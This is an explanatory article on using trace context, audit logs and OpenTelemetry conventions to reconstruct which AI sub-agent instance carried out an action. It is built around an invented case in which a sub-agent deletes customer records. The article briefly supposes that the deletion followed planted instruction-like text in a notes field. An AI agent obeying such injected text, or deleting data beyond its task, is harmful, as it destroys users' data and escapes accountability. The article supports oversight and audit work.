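# Distributed tracing and audit logs for reconstructing which AI agent instance acted

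## What must be reconstructed after an agent instance has gone

Distributed tracing follows one request through all the programs that handle it, so that engineers can see which program called which and how long each step took. Audit logging keeps evidence of who did what, for people who may need to check it months later. Both practices predate AI agents, which make them harder because an agent can start other agents, hand them work and exit within minutes, while the changes they made to a database or a mailbox remain. Attribution means working out afterwards which agent performed a particular action. Knowing which agent deleted a file does not settle whether its user, its developer or nobody is at fault.

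### Agents, definitions, instances and sessions

An agent is a language model running in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides each pass through the loop into three steps, in which the agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the available tools, and observes the outcome. The model itself produces only text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions, such as running a command or calling a web service, and returns the results to the model as text. An investigator may therefore find that the company running the model has the text that requested a deletion but no record of whether the deletion happened.

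An agent definition is the stored configuration that specifies which model an agent uses, what instructions it gets and which tools it may call. An agent instance is one running copy of a definition, with its own start, end and context, meaning the instructions, messages and tool results that the model reads at each step. Vendors use the word "agent" for either. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which documents a hosting service, uses "agent" for the configuration and "session" for "a running agent instance within an environment". Customers can start as many sessions as they like from one agent.

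A sub-agent is an agent instance that another instance has started. Under the default settings in Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, up to 20 sub-agents can run at once, in up to three layers. For bigger jobs, a script can coordinate dozens to hundreds. The model decides when to start sub-agents and how many, so nobody knows in advance which instances a task will produce.

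A single "session" can cover several agent instances or several machines. In Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a session contains the main agent and all its sub-agents. Each has its own thread with a separate conversation history, but they share one sandbox (the closed-off environment where they run commands), one file system and one set of credentials. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), a session can outlast the machine it runs on. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each session gets a small virtual machine, which by default stops after 15 minutes of inactivity or eight hours in total. The next call under the same session identifier starts a new machine. Whether that machine hosts the old instance or a new one presumably depends on whether the earlier context was restored. In Anthropic's toolkit, a resumed sub-agent counts as the same one and keeps its identifier and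 whole conversation history.

### Why instances vanish

Agent instances mostly disappear by design. At the end of a session, AWS destroys the virtual machine and wipes its memory so that nothing one user's agent handled can leak into another user's session. This also removes evidence, and anything on disk is lost too unless the operator has set up storage that outlives the machine.

Contexts disappear for a different reason, which is that a parent agent doesn't need all the text its sub-agents read. A sub-agent may read dozens of files, but it returns only its final message, and the parent may summarise even that. The parent's transcript is therefore a poor record of what the sub-agent did along the way. Parallel work makes reconstruction harder, because several copies of one agent definition can start together and finish within seconds, before anyone has looked.

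When an agent instance ends, its running computation is lost, but a vendor or operator can still keep a transcript. Anthropic stores each session's history in its hosted service until the customer deletes it, and its toolkit writes each sub-agent's transcript to a separate file, subject to a cleanup period. How much outlasts an instance therefore depends largely on settings that somebody chose, or left at the default, before anything went wrong.

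An investigator cannot replace a missing transcript by running a new copy from the same definition, because the same prompt may lead to materially different actions on successive runs. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, rules out behaviour as an identity signal for this reason.

### An invented incident

Suppose Dana asks an orchestrating agent, which splits a job up and hands out the parts, to tidy the database where Dana's employer keeps customer details. The orchestrator starts three sub-agents, A, B and C, from one definition. All three use one service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. They reach the database through another company's tool server, a service that runs tools for agents, commonly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such calls.

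At 14:03:07 one of the three deletes 4,112 records. By 14:05 they have all exited. Nobody notices the loss for 40 days.

### Five questions inside "which agent did it?"

The obvious question on day 40 has at least five meanings. One of them involves a deployment, which is an agent definition together with the credentials and environment an operator runs it with.

| Question | Answer for the deletion at 14:03:07 | What else fits that answer |
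| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model? | The one that the definition names | A, B and C, and every other customer's agents on that model |
| Which definition? | The one from which the orchestrator started its sub-agents | A, B and C, and any other copy, whoever started it |
| Which deployment? | The one that uses the service account | A, B and C, and any other job on that account |
| Which instance? | A, B or C | Nothing else, once somebody finds the answer |
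| On whose behalf? | Dana's | A, B and C, the orchestrator, and anything else Dana has set running |

Correctly identifying the model, the agent definition, the deployment and the person does not help the investigator determine whether instance A, B or C acted.

Even if the records single out B, its definition may be missing, because Anthropic allows "inline" agents, which the parent agent defines when it delegates the work and which nobody saves. An agent on the same service can also consult a second, more capable model during a task, so two models may contribute to a single decision. AWS does not enforce any link between sessions and users, and leaves it to the customer's software to record which session served whom. If that software kept no such record, the investigator has a session identifier but nothing linking it to Dana.

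A log can also identify the instance that acted but omit the one that sent it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not who initiated the task, so it can't be used to trace responsibility past the second agent.

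In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) approach the same ambiguity as a question of legal liability. They begin with a story in which investigators trace an intrusion to a home network and find that some of the agents involved shut down months earlier. They separate "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into persistent units with stable goals that the law could sanction directly. Neither is the same as identifying the instance that acted, since a sub-agent that lasts two minutes is hardly a persistent unit, and one can trace the deletion to Dana without knowing which sub-agent carried it out. Still, Arbel and colleagues point out that thin identity depends on telling AIs apart, because otherwise one AI's act may be attributed to another's principal. If B had been working for a colleague of Dana's on the same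 service account, investigators would have had to identify the right instance before they could identify the right person.

A, B and C shared a model, instructions, an account and a user, but each had its own context, because each took a different part of the work and read different records. It matters which of them made the deletion, because the cause and the remedy can't be worked out from what they shared. If C made it because a customer's notes field contained text that looked like an instruction, the remedy is to find who planted the text, and everything else C did in those two minutes is suspect. If A made it after mistaking old customers for duplicates, the remedy is better instructions, and the work of B and C may well be sound.

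*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends an identity record that covers the instance, the operator, the authorising person or process, the available tools, the scope and duration of the delegated authority, and the evidence needed to reconstruct later actions. An investigator could use this record to identify the instance and the person, and would have much of what is needed to identify the deployment. The record does not include the model or the definition, so the investigator would need another source for them.

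### Logs, traces, telemetry and audit records

A log is a series of time-stamped entries that a program writes as events occur. A trace records one piece of work as a set of spans, each describing one timed operation, which share a trace identifier and usually form a tree. Telemetry is the general term for the traces, logs and metrics (measurements such as error rates) that a system exports so that engineers can monitor and debug it. An audit record is an entry kept as evidence of an action, and the set of audit records is meant to be complete and safe from later change. The same deletion could be recorded in all of these. Engineers can discard much of their telemetry without harm, but gaps in audit records defeat their purpose.

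Expectations for agents now lean towards auditing. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Auditability is one of the report's ten principles. Under it, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers should protect the logs and make tampering evident. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer, probably the employer in Dana's case, is responsible for keeping their audit trails coherent. The report is non-binding guidance, and it acknowledges that practice is uneven and that much about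 multi-agent systems still needs research.

### What might survive on day 40

Five kinds of record could bear on the deletion, and they sit with several different parties.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | Prospects after 40 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider's | The company that runs the model | The text in which the model asked for the deletion | Poor under common defaults |
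| Agent runtime's | Dana's employer, or the vendor that hosts the agents | A transcript for each instance, with an identifier | Depends on cleanup settings |
| Tool server's | The other company | The call, its time and the account behind it | Depends on that company's policy |
| Database's | Dana's employer, or its hosting company | The loss of 4,112 records, the time and the account | Depends on which logs the database keeps |
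| Operating system's | Whoever runs the machines | Processes, files and network connections | Poor, unless someone copied the records off the machine |

The model provider's copy is the most likely to be missing. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and some customers get approval to exclude their content from them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives a 30-day limit for API data, with exceptions. For example, the company may keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety classifiers flag it. An investigator who starts on day 40 will therefore usually be too late. Transcripts of agents that ran on Anthropic's hosting service may still be available, because Anthropic keeps them until the customer deletes them, according to its *API and data retention*.

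Providers also offer audit logs, but these are not records of what agents did. The audit log for OpenAI's developer platform covers administrative events, such as changes to users, keys and service accounts, and is separate from the content of requests. It could help to show who created the service account that A, B and C used, but not what they did with it.

The agent runtime is the most promising source, because it is the only place where A, B and C were separate to begin with. In Anthropic's toolkit, every message from inside a sub-agent carries the identifier of the call that started that sub-agent, and in one version it also carries an identifier for the sub-agent itself. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers of the hosted service can see "which agent did what, in what order, and why" in its console. The tool server and the database may have received only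 the service account's identity, in which case their entries for A, B and C look alike. Operating-system records may not distinguish the three either if they ran in one shared sandbox. The tool server's records are also outside the employer's control. OpenAI warns its customers that whatever they send to an MCP server falls under that server's retention policy. Nian and colleagues observe that in deployments spanning several companies, there may be no single party that holds the complete trace.

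The identity of whoever made a change can be the hardest part of an audit record to recover, as a failure at OpenAI showed. In November 2025 the company split up an internal service and left out a setting, and for about three months the new service dropped audit events for 18 kinds of administrative change, including the creation and deletion of keys, users and projects. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the problem, and OpenAI learned of it from a customer in February 2026. Engineers could rebuild many of the missing entries from other stored data, but not the "actor" field, which contains the user or service account behind each change and the network address it came from, because no other system had kept those details. OpenAI has since begun adding the actor to the database objects as a second source.

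## How trace and span identifiers link an agent's calls

Distributed tracing can separate A, B and C in the tool server's log even though they share a service account, because participating programs send two random numbers with each call. One number is the same for all the work that began with Dana's request, and the other changes with every operation. If the tool server stores both, an investigator can match the deletion to the call that requested it and work back to the sub-agent that made the call.

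*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the tracing scheme that Google's engineers developed for their own services. The scheme gives every span its own identifier and a pointer to its parent.

### The traceparent value

Tracing vendors used to pass these numbers along in formats of their own, so a trace could break when a request moved between two vendors' customers. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that maintains many of the web's formats, gives them a common one. On the web it travels in HTTP headers, the named fields sent ahead of a request's content. The main header is `traceparent`. If B made the deletion, its call to the tool server might carry this one:

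`traceparent: 00-7c1e9a04d25b4f688e3307ab51f0c9d2-c47d20ee513b8a96-01`

The value is 55 characters long. Hyphens separate four fields, all in lowercase hexadecimal, where two characters stand for one byte.

| Field | Size | Value here | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 1 byte | `00` | The version of the format; `ff` is invalid |
| Trace identifier | 16 bytes | `7c1e…c9d2` | The whole trace; all zeros is invalid |
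| Parent identifier | 8 bytes | `c47d…8a96` | The caller's current span; all zeros is invalid |
| Flags | 1 byte | `01` | Eight on/off bits, of which version 00 defines one |

The third field's name is confusing because the field identifies the span making the call, which is a parent only in relation to the receiver's span. Here `c47d20ee513b8a96` identifies B's own tool-call span, and the tool server's span will be its child.

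Version 00 defines one flag, "sampled", and a value of 1 means the caller may have recorded its span. A draft of the next version adds a flag for traces whose identifiers are random enough in their last 56 bits for tracing systems to base sampling decisions on them, according to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that makes tools for producing and exporting telemetry.

Separate machines can create identifiers without coordinating because the identifiers are random. A trace identifier has 2^128 possible values, so chance duplicates are not a practical concern. A span identifier has only 2^64 possible values. Among *n* random identifiers, the expected number of matching pairs is about *n*²/2 divided by the number of possible values, or about 2.7 for ten billion spans. An investigator searching a large company's records should therefore match on the trace and span identifiers together.

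### Tracestate and baggage

A second header, `tracestate`, lets several tracing products follow the same trace. It is a list of up to 32 entries, each with a product's key and a value that only that product needs to parse. Each product keeps one entry for its latest position in the trace and moves that entry to the left end of the list when updating it.

This could help in Dana's case if the database sits behind a web service that Dana's employer runs. Suppose the employer and the tool company use different tracing products, and the tool server's call to that service arrives with this header:

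`tracestate: toolco=9e620d47bc18f3a5,danaco=c47d20ee513b8a96`

The `traceparent` beside it would point to a span in the tool company's store, which the employer can't search. But the `danaco` entry contains the last span that the employer's own product recorded, which is B's tool call, so the employer could get from the database back to B without the tool company's help. This works only if the tool server forwards the list intact. W3C tells vendors to pass `tracestate` on and discourages them from deleting other vendors' entries, but does not forbid deletion.

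W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) defines baggage, a separate header in which an application's developers can send any data they choose, such as `baggage: userId=alice`. Platforms must forward the whole list if it has no more than 64 entries and 8,192 bytes, and may drop entries beyond that. Dana's employer could use baggage to send a readable label, such as `subagent=B`, but the label would be useful later only if the tool server copied it into its records. Sending Dana's name is a worse idea when the tool server belongs to another company, since W3C advises applications to remove private information they don't want other systems to receive. W3C bans personal information from `traceparent` and `tracestate` altogether.

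### Passing the context on, step by step

The trace context consists of the values that must accompany a call: the trace identifier, the caller's span identifier, the flags and any `tracestate`. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* uses "injecting" for writing these values into an outgoing call and "extracting" for reading them at the other end.

1. The caller starts a span, gives it a new identifier and notes the time. If another span is already active, the new one becomes its child and takes over its trace identifier. Otherwise the new span is a root, and the tracing library generates a new trace identifier.
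2. The caller injects the trace identifier and the new span's identifier into the outgoing call.
3. The receiver extracts and checks them. If `traceparent` is missing or malformed, it starts a new trace and discards any `tracestate`.
4. The receiver starts a span of its own with the same trace identifier, a new span identifier and the caller's span as parent. When it makes further calls, it sends its own span identifier in place of the caller's.
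5. Each program notes when its span ends, and sends the finished span to the tracing back end, the service that stores and displays traces.

A call carries only the identifiers, and the spans reach the back end separately. Sigelman and colleagues chose this design for Dapper for two reasons. Traces at Google often had thousands of spans, which would have dwarfed replies of less than ten kilobytes if sent with them. Many programs answered their caller before the work they had started was complete, so their replies could not have included all the spans. The second reason also applies to agents when a parent lets a sub-agent continue in the background.

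A proxy can also forward `traceparent` unchanged without recording anything. The trace stays connected, but the proxy does not appear in it. An investigator therefore cannot conclude that a call bypassed a gateway just because the gateway is missing from the trace.

### The deletion as a trace

If everyone involved had tracing on, every program forwarded the context, and B made the deletion, the trace `7c1e9a04d25b4f688e3307ab51f0c9d2` would include these spans, along with many others for model requests and database reads.

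| Span | Parent | Operation | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `a1f05c3e9b27d814` | none | Orchestrator handles Dana's request | 14:02:41.0 | 14:05:20.3 |
| `1d4b7702e6c93f58` | `a1f05c3e9b27d814` | Orchestrator starts A and waits | 14:02:52.1 | 14:04:31.6 |
| `2e90b8d14a7f0c63` | `a1f05c3e9b27d814` | Orchestrator starts B and waits | 14:02:52.2 | 14:04:48.0 |
| `3fa611c708e295bd` | `a1f05c3e9b27d814` | Orchestrator starts C and waits | 14:02:52.4 | 14:04:12.9 |
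| `c47d20ee513b8a96` | `2e90b8d14a7f0c63` | B calls the delete tool | 14:03:06.8 | 14:03:07.9 |
| `58b3f1a96e04d27c` | `c47d20ee513b8a96` | Tool server handles the call | 14:03:06.9 | 14:03:07.8 |
| `9e620d47bc18f3a5` | `58b3f1a96e04d27c` | Tool server sends the delete command | 14:03:07.0 | 14:03:07.7 |

The agent runtime would produce the first five spans and the tool server the last two. The spans may reach the back end in any order. The back end groups all spans with the same trace identifier, then attaches each one to the span that its parent identifier specifies. The span without a parent is the root, and Google Cloud's tracing service stores its parent field as empty.

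On day 40 an investigator would read the table in the other direction, starting from the delete command `9e62…`. Its parent is `58b3…`, whose parent is B's call `c47d…`. That call belongs to `2e90…`, the orchestrator's operation that started B, which is under Dana's request. This layout follows Anthropic's toolkit, which puts a sub-agent's model requests and tool calls under the parent agent's tool call that started the sub-agent.

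A, B and C all have the same trace identifier, so it leads only to Dana's request. The chain of parent spans distinguishes them. If the runtime had lost span `c47d…`, the tool server's span would point to a missing parent, and the investigator would again have three candidates. The identifiers also contain no names, so the chain shows only that the deletion came from the sub-agent that operation `2e90…` started. A label on that operation's span would have to show that the sub-agent was B.

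### When a link replaces the parent

OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* allows a span at most one parent. When work has several causes, its span can have links, which are references to other spans in the same trace or a different one. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* gives the example of a program that processes a batch of items from many requests. When several parallel operations feed into a final one, it recommends linking the final span to all of them and advises against setting a parent. If the orchestrator ended by combining the reports of A, B and C, the span for that step would have three links.

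Links also connect separate traces. A service may start its own trace instead of continuing one that arrives from outside, and link it to the caller's span. Long background jobs can work the same way. Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic's toolkit runs underneath, can send `traceparent` with each request to the model. The reply contains a reference to Anthropic's own trace of that request, which Claude Code stores as a link. An investigator who searches only for `7c1e…` will miss anything recorded in linked traces, so they also need to collect the links and search for their trace identifiers.

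### Where there are no HTTP headers

Agents often run programs on their own machine without using HTTP. The context can then be carried in environment variables, which are named values that a process receives from its parent when it starts. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* converts the header names to capitals, giving `TRACEPARENT` and `TRACESTATE`. The proposal behind it, *Environment Variable Specification for Context and Baggage Propagation*, acknowledges that several tools had adopted these names before there was any rule. A parent that starts several processes should give each its own copy of the environment. If the orchestrator ran A, B and C as separate processes from one copy, all three would have the same parent span, and the back end would attach their work to the same place.

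With Anthropic's toolkit, a developer's application can pass its trace context to Claude Code in `TRACEPARENT`, so that the agent's run appears inside the application's trace. Claude Code also uses the variable to give each shell command the context of the tool call that ran it. If B had deleted the records with a script instead of the tool server, the script's spans could have joined the trace only if the script read `TRACEPARENT` and produced spans. Tracing in Claude Code is a beta feature and is off by default. When someone types prompts directly into Claude Code, it ignores an incoming `TRACEPARENT`, because the surrounding system may have set it to an unrelated value.

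Tool servers need another method. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a plain-text format for requests and replies. A client can send them over HTTP or exchange them with a local server process through its standard input and output (stdio), which has no headers. An environment variable doesn't work either, because the server reads it only once, at startup, while the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lets clients send unrelated requests to the same process one after another. A and B could share a server process, so the context has to go inside each message, in MCP's `_meta` field for additional data.

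Developers were already using `_meta` for this when Cole (2025), in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*, proposed in April 2025 to make it official. The proposal, numbered SEP-414 (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal), reserves the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, with values in the W3C formats. It became part of the specification released on 28 July 2026, where the Model Context Protocol changelog puts it among the minor changes. With it, B's call might look like this:

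```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_records",
    "arguments": { "filter": "duplicate = true" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e9a04d25b4f688e3307ab51f0c9d2-c47d20ee513b8a96-01"
    }
  }
}
```

Unlike the protocol's own keys, `traceparent` has no prefix, and the proposal is mainly about allowing this exception to MCP's naming rules. Cole worried that some developers would write `traceparent` and others a prefixed version, which would break traces wherever systems using different names connected. The `id` of 17 can't replace a span identifier because a client may reuse the number once it has received the reply.

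The same release removed sessions so that any copy of a server could handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the previous version, a remote server could issue a session identifier that the client had to repeat on every later request. Trace context is now more valuable to investigators because a tool company that used to group calls by session needs another way to group them, and the trace identifier is an obvious candidate.

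MCP specifies the keys and formats for trace context but does not require clients to send it, and its software development kits (SDKs) differ in how they handle it. The C# SDK passes trace context along automatically. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the Ruby SDK delivers the three values to the tool's code unchanged, and developers must pass them to a tracing library themselves. Developers using the Ruby SDK on the client side must also supply the values with each call. The TypeScript SDK takes the same approach, according to the code change *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*. A tool server built with an up-to-date SDK may therefore receive B's `traceparent` and never store it. Claude Code sends `traceparent` as an ordinary header when it calls a tool server over HTTP, so a server that checks only `_meta` could miss it.

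The Agent Client Protocol, which connects programs such as code editors to agents, has the same problem because it also runs over stdio. Cole wrote the corresponding proposal, which reserves the same three keys in `_meta` as a recommendation. The project marked it complete in June 2026. Tracing software written for one protocol can largely work with the other. The Agent2Agent protocol, which agents use to exchange tasks and messages, runs over HTTP, so it can use the standard headers.

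### What a complete trace gives an investigator

Parentage is the most useful information in the trace of Dana's request because it distinguishes three sub-agents that otherwise look identical from outside. But a parent in a trace is only the operation that made the call. Suppose B read a customer's notes at 14:02:58, found text there that looked like an instruction, and deleted the records because of it. The read and the deletion would both be children of `2e90…`. The trace would show that the same sub-agent did both and that the read came first, but not that the read led to the deletion. The investigator would need B's transcript for that, and by default Claude Code leaves prompts, tool inputs and tool results out of its spans.

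Start and end times show the order of events and which sub-agents were running at the same moment, but they come from different machines, whose clocks may disagree. Sigelman and colleagues corrected for this by using the fact that a server cannot receive a request before the client sends it, or send its reply after the client has received it. Suppose the tool server's clock was slow, and its span for the deletion ran from 14:03:04.1 to 14:03:05.0, while B's call ran from 14:03:06.8 to 14:03:07.9 by the employer's clock. The server can't have started before 06.8, so its clock was at least 2.7 seconds behind. It can't have finished after 07.9, so its clock was at most 2.9 seconds behind. An investigator can then correct the server's other entries from around that time to within a fifth of a second, including those that belong to no trace. This doesn't work between A and B, since neither called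 the other.

Finally, the identifiers are a join key, a value shared by two sets of records that lets someone match their entries. OpenTelemetry's libraries can write the current trace and span identifiers into ordinary log entries. If the tool server's log has `7c1e…` and `58b3…` next to the deletion, the investigator can find the matching span, and from there B's call, without relying on the time or the service account. Claude Code's event log can carry the identifiers even when it isn't set up to export spans, provided that a developer's application or script started it and supplied a `TRACEPARENT`. An employer without a tracing product might therefore still be able to match its agents' logs to another company's. The database's own log will contain the identifiers only if the tool server sends them with the delete command in a form that the database logs. Otherwise, the investigator has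 to match the 4,112 deletions to `9e62…` by time, account and number of records.

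## What the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI record about agents

The span for operation `2e90…` needs a label to show that the operation started B. Such labels, called attributes, consist of a name and a value, but the trace format does not fix the names. If one tracing library writes `agent` and another writes `assistant_name`, a search for either name misses the records that use the other. A semantic convention sets one name for every tool to use when recording the same fact. OpenTelemetry's *package semconv* defines the project's conventions as "agreed standardized naming patterns". The project publishes them for web requests, messaging systems and much else. According to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the database company Greptime, the project set up a group for generative AI in April 2024. The names that group has defined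 begin with `gen_ai.`.

### Operations and their spans

Each span has an operation name from a standard list, and five of these operations matter most for agents. A span's kind is `CLIENT` when the work happens in another program and `INTERNAL` when it happens in the same one.

| Operation | What the span covers | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | `CLIENT` |
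| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | `CLIENT` for a remote service, `INTERNAL` for an agent in the same process |
| `invoke_workflow` | A coordinated process made up of several agents or other operations | `INTERNAL` |
| `chat` | One request to a model | Usually `CLIENT` |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | `INTERNAL` |

Starting B produces an `invoke_agent` span, so an investigator looking for the moment B began needs to search for that operation, not `create_agent`. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, `create_agent` describes creating an agent on a service that stores it, which may have happened months before Dana's request.

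If the employer's software followed the conventions and A, B and C shared a definition named `record-cleaner`, the trace from the previous section would look like this. The letters are for the reader and would not be in the trace.

```
invoke_agent orchestrator              a1f0…
├── chat
├── invoke_agent record-cleaner        1d4b…   (A)
├── invoke_agent record-cleaner        2e90…   (B)
│   ├── chat
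│   ├── tools/call delete_records      c47d…   B's call
│   │   └── tools/call delete_records  58b3…   tool server
│   │       └── delete command         9e62…
│   └── chat
└── invoke_agent record-cleaner        3fa6…   (C)
```

A tool that runs inside the agent's program would appear as `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name. Calls to an MCP server follow a separate convention, which uses a `CLIENT` span on the agent's side and a `SERVER` span on the tool server's side. If other software has already recorded the call, the MCP software should add its attributes to the existing span instead of duplicating it, as Greptime explains.

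The same arrangement of agents can produce different traces depending on the framework used to build it. The OpenTelemetry conventions call for an `invoke_workflow` span only where the tracing software can reliably distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI should produce one because it has a separate concept of a "crew" of agents. ADK's workflow agents already produce `invoke_agent` spans, so it should not add an `invoke_workflow` span. The absence of an `invoke_workflow` span therefore doesn't show that an agent worked alone.

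### The identity attributes

Each attribute has a requirement level. Tracing software must include "required" attributes, and must include "conditionally required" ones when a stated condition holds. It should normally include "recommended" attributes, and it includes "opt-in" ones only if somebody turns them on.

| Attribute | What it identifies | Spans that list it | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
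| `gen_ai.agent.id` | An agent | `create_agent`, `invoke_agent` | Conditionally required, "if applicable" |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | An agent, in readable form | `create_agent`, `invoke_agent` | Conditionally required, when available |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | A version of an agent | `create_agent`, `invoke_agent` | Conditionally required, when available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | A conversation, "session" or "thread" | `invoke_agent`, `chat` | Conditionally required, when available |
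| `gen_ai.response.id` | One reply from a model | `chat` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | One tool call | `execute_tool` | Recommended, if available |

The conventions require only two attributes on every `invoke_agent` span, the operation name and the provider (such as `openai`), so a span can comply without identifying the agent.

`gen_ai.agent.name` gives people reading the trace a name for the agent, such as "Math Tutor" or "Fiction Writer", and names need not be unique. tianpan.co's *Agent Identifiability* (2026), an engineering blog article, reports that most frameworks either ignore the conventions or fill in a generic label, such as the name of a class in the framework's code.

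`gen_ai.agent.version` helps identify which definition acted, because someone may have edited the `record-cleaner` instructions in the 40 days since the deletion. It doesn't distinguish between A, B and C, which all started from the same version.

The `gen_ai.response.id` attribute links a `chat` span to the model provider's record of the same reply. An earlier edition of OpenTelemetry's page on agent spans also recommended it on `invoke_agent` spans, although a run usually involves many replies. The later edition omits it from those spans.

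`gen_ai.tool.call.id` links a tool call to the model's request for it. The request is in the text of a model reply, so an investigator needs that text, or a transcript that includes it, to use the link.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* doesn't list an agent identifier, agent name or conversation identifier among the attributes of the `execute_tool` span, which records the action itself. An investigator has to follow the parent identifiers up to an `invoke_agent` span to learn anything about the agent. Some software breaks that path. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal for the web publishing system Drupal, would map Drupal's thread labels to `gen_ai.conversation.id`, but it leaves for later making sub-agents' spans true children of the spans that called them.

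### Why the agent identifier fits A, B and C alike

OpenTelemetry describes `gen_ai.agent.id` as the "unique identifier of the GenAI agent", which could mean an agent's definition or a running instance of it. The example value, `asst_5j66UpCpwteGg4YSxUnt7lPY`, suggests a definition. Values of that form come from OpenAI's Assistants API, where a developer stores an assistant's model, instructions and tools and can then run it many times under the same ID.

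The rest of the page supports this reading. The identifier appears on `create_agent` spans, which record the creation of an agent that a service stores for later use. The page also lists a version attribute, which suits a definition but has no obvious use for a running copy. tianpan.co calls the identifier a vendor identifier rather than one for a particular task. The AI company TinyFish also reads the agent attributes as naming the software that ran.

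So if the employer's software fills in `gen_ai.agent.id` as the example suggests, all three `invoke_agent record-cleaner` spans will have the same value. A search for that value on day 40 would return A, B, C and every other run of the definition, including any that Dana's colleagues started. The value would identify the definition but not the instance.

The wording doesn't forbid a framework from generating a new value for each run, though, and a developer whose agents have no stored identifier might well do that. Investigators can check the spans: if sibling `invoke_agent` spans share a value, or the value reappears days later in unrelated traces, it probably identifies an agent definition rather than a single run.

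### Three candidates for an instance identifier

Three values already in OpenTelemetry's data might serve instead: the identifier of the `invoke_agent` span, `gen_ai.conversation.id`, and `service.instance.id`. The last identifies a running copy of a program, and OpenTelemetry's libraries attach it to everything that program exports.

| Candidate | Parallel copies | Retry with a fresh context | Resumed session |
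| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `invoke_agent` span identifier | Separates them | Separates the attempts | Splits one instance into two |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Merges them if it holds a session identifier | Merges the attempts if the identifier stays the same | Keeps the instance together |
| `service.instance.id` | Merges them if they share a process | Merges the attempts if they share a process | Splits the instance if a new process takes over |

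The span identifier distinguishes A, B and C, which ran in parallel and only once each, because each has its own `invoke_agent` span. The deletion is a descendant of `2e90…`, but an investigator can trace it there only if no span in between is missing.

`gen_ai.conversation.id` is harder to judge because its description treats "session" and "thread" as the same thing. On Anthropic's hosting service, sub-agents share a session but have separate threads, so a library that writes the thread identifier gives A, B and C different values, while one that writes the session identifier gives all three the same value. Where developers keep the conversation history themselves, the attribute may be missing because OpenTelemetry leaves it to them to add.

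`service.instance.id` identifies a running program, which can contain several agent instances, including sub-agents. It would distinguish A, B and C only if the employer ran each one as a separate process with its own value.

Retries complicate this because "retry" can refer to several different events. If B's delete call timed out and B tried again, the trace would have two tool spans under one `invoke_agent` span, and each of the three candidates would have the same value for both calls. Only the `invoke_agent` span identifier would be certain to distinguish those calls from A's and C's. If the orchestrator instead rejected B's report and started a new sub-agent, with an empty context, to do the same work, that sub-agent would be a different instance. It would have a new span identifier but might share B's session identifier and process.

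tianpan.co recommends an instance identifier that stays the same across retries, so that engineers can find everything one "logical" worker did. That is convenient for debugging. For attribution it can hide the answer, because the first attempt may have read a note with planted instructions that the second never saw. An investigator needs to separate the attempts, and a second field could then group them.

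If B had instead paused after the deletion and resumed the next morning with its whole conversation restored, it would still be the same instance, but its work would have two `invoke_agent` spans, probably in two traces. The conversation identifier would connect them. However, if AWS starts a new machine for an old session and nobody restores the earlier context, one conversation identifier covers two instances.

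None of the three works in all these cases. A reliable instance identifier would need to be created when the instance starts, stay the same when it resumes and appear on every span and log entry the instance produces. The employer can add such an attribute now under its own name, and tianpan.co advises teams to do this without waiting for the conventions. However, other companies' tools won't recognise the name, which is the problem semantic conventions exist to solve.

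### How settled the names are

These names are likely to change. Every recent version of the conventions up to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI, as Greptime's version history shows.

| Version | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| 1.37 | A new format for chat history; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Details of tool calls; guidance on the kind of `invoke_agent` spans |
| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
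| 1.40 | Spans for retrieving documents |
| 1.41 | `invoke_workflow`; separate `invoke_agent` definitions for remote and in-process agents; the tool's name in `execute_tool` span names |

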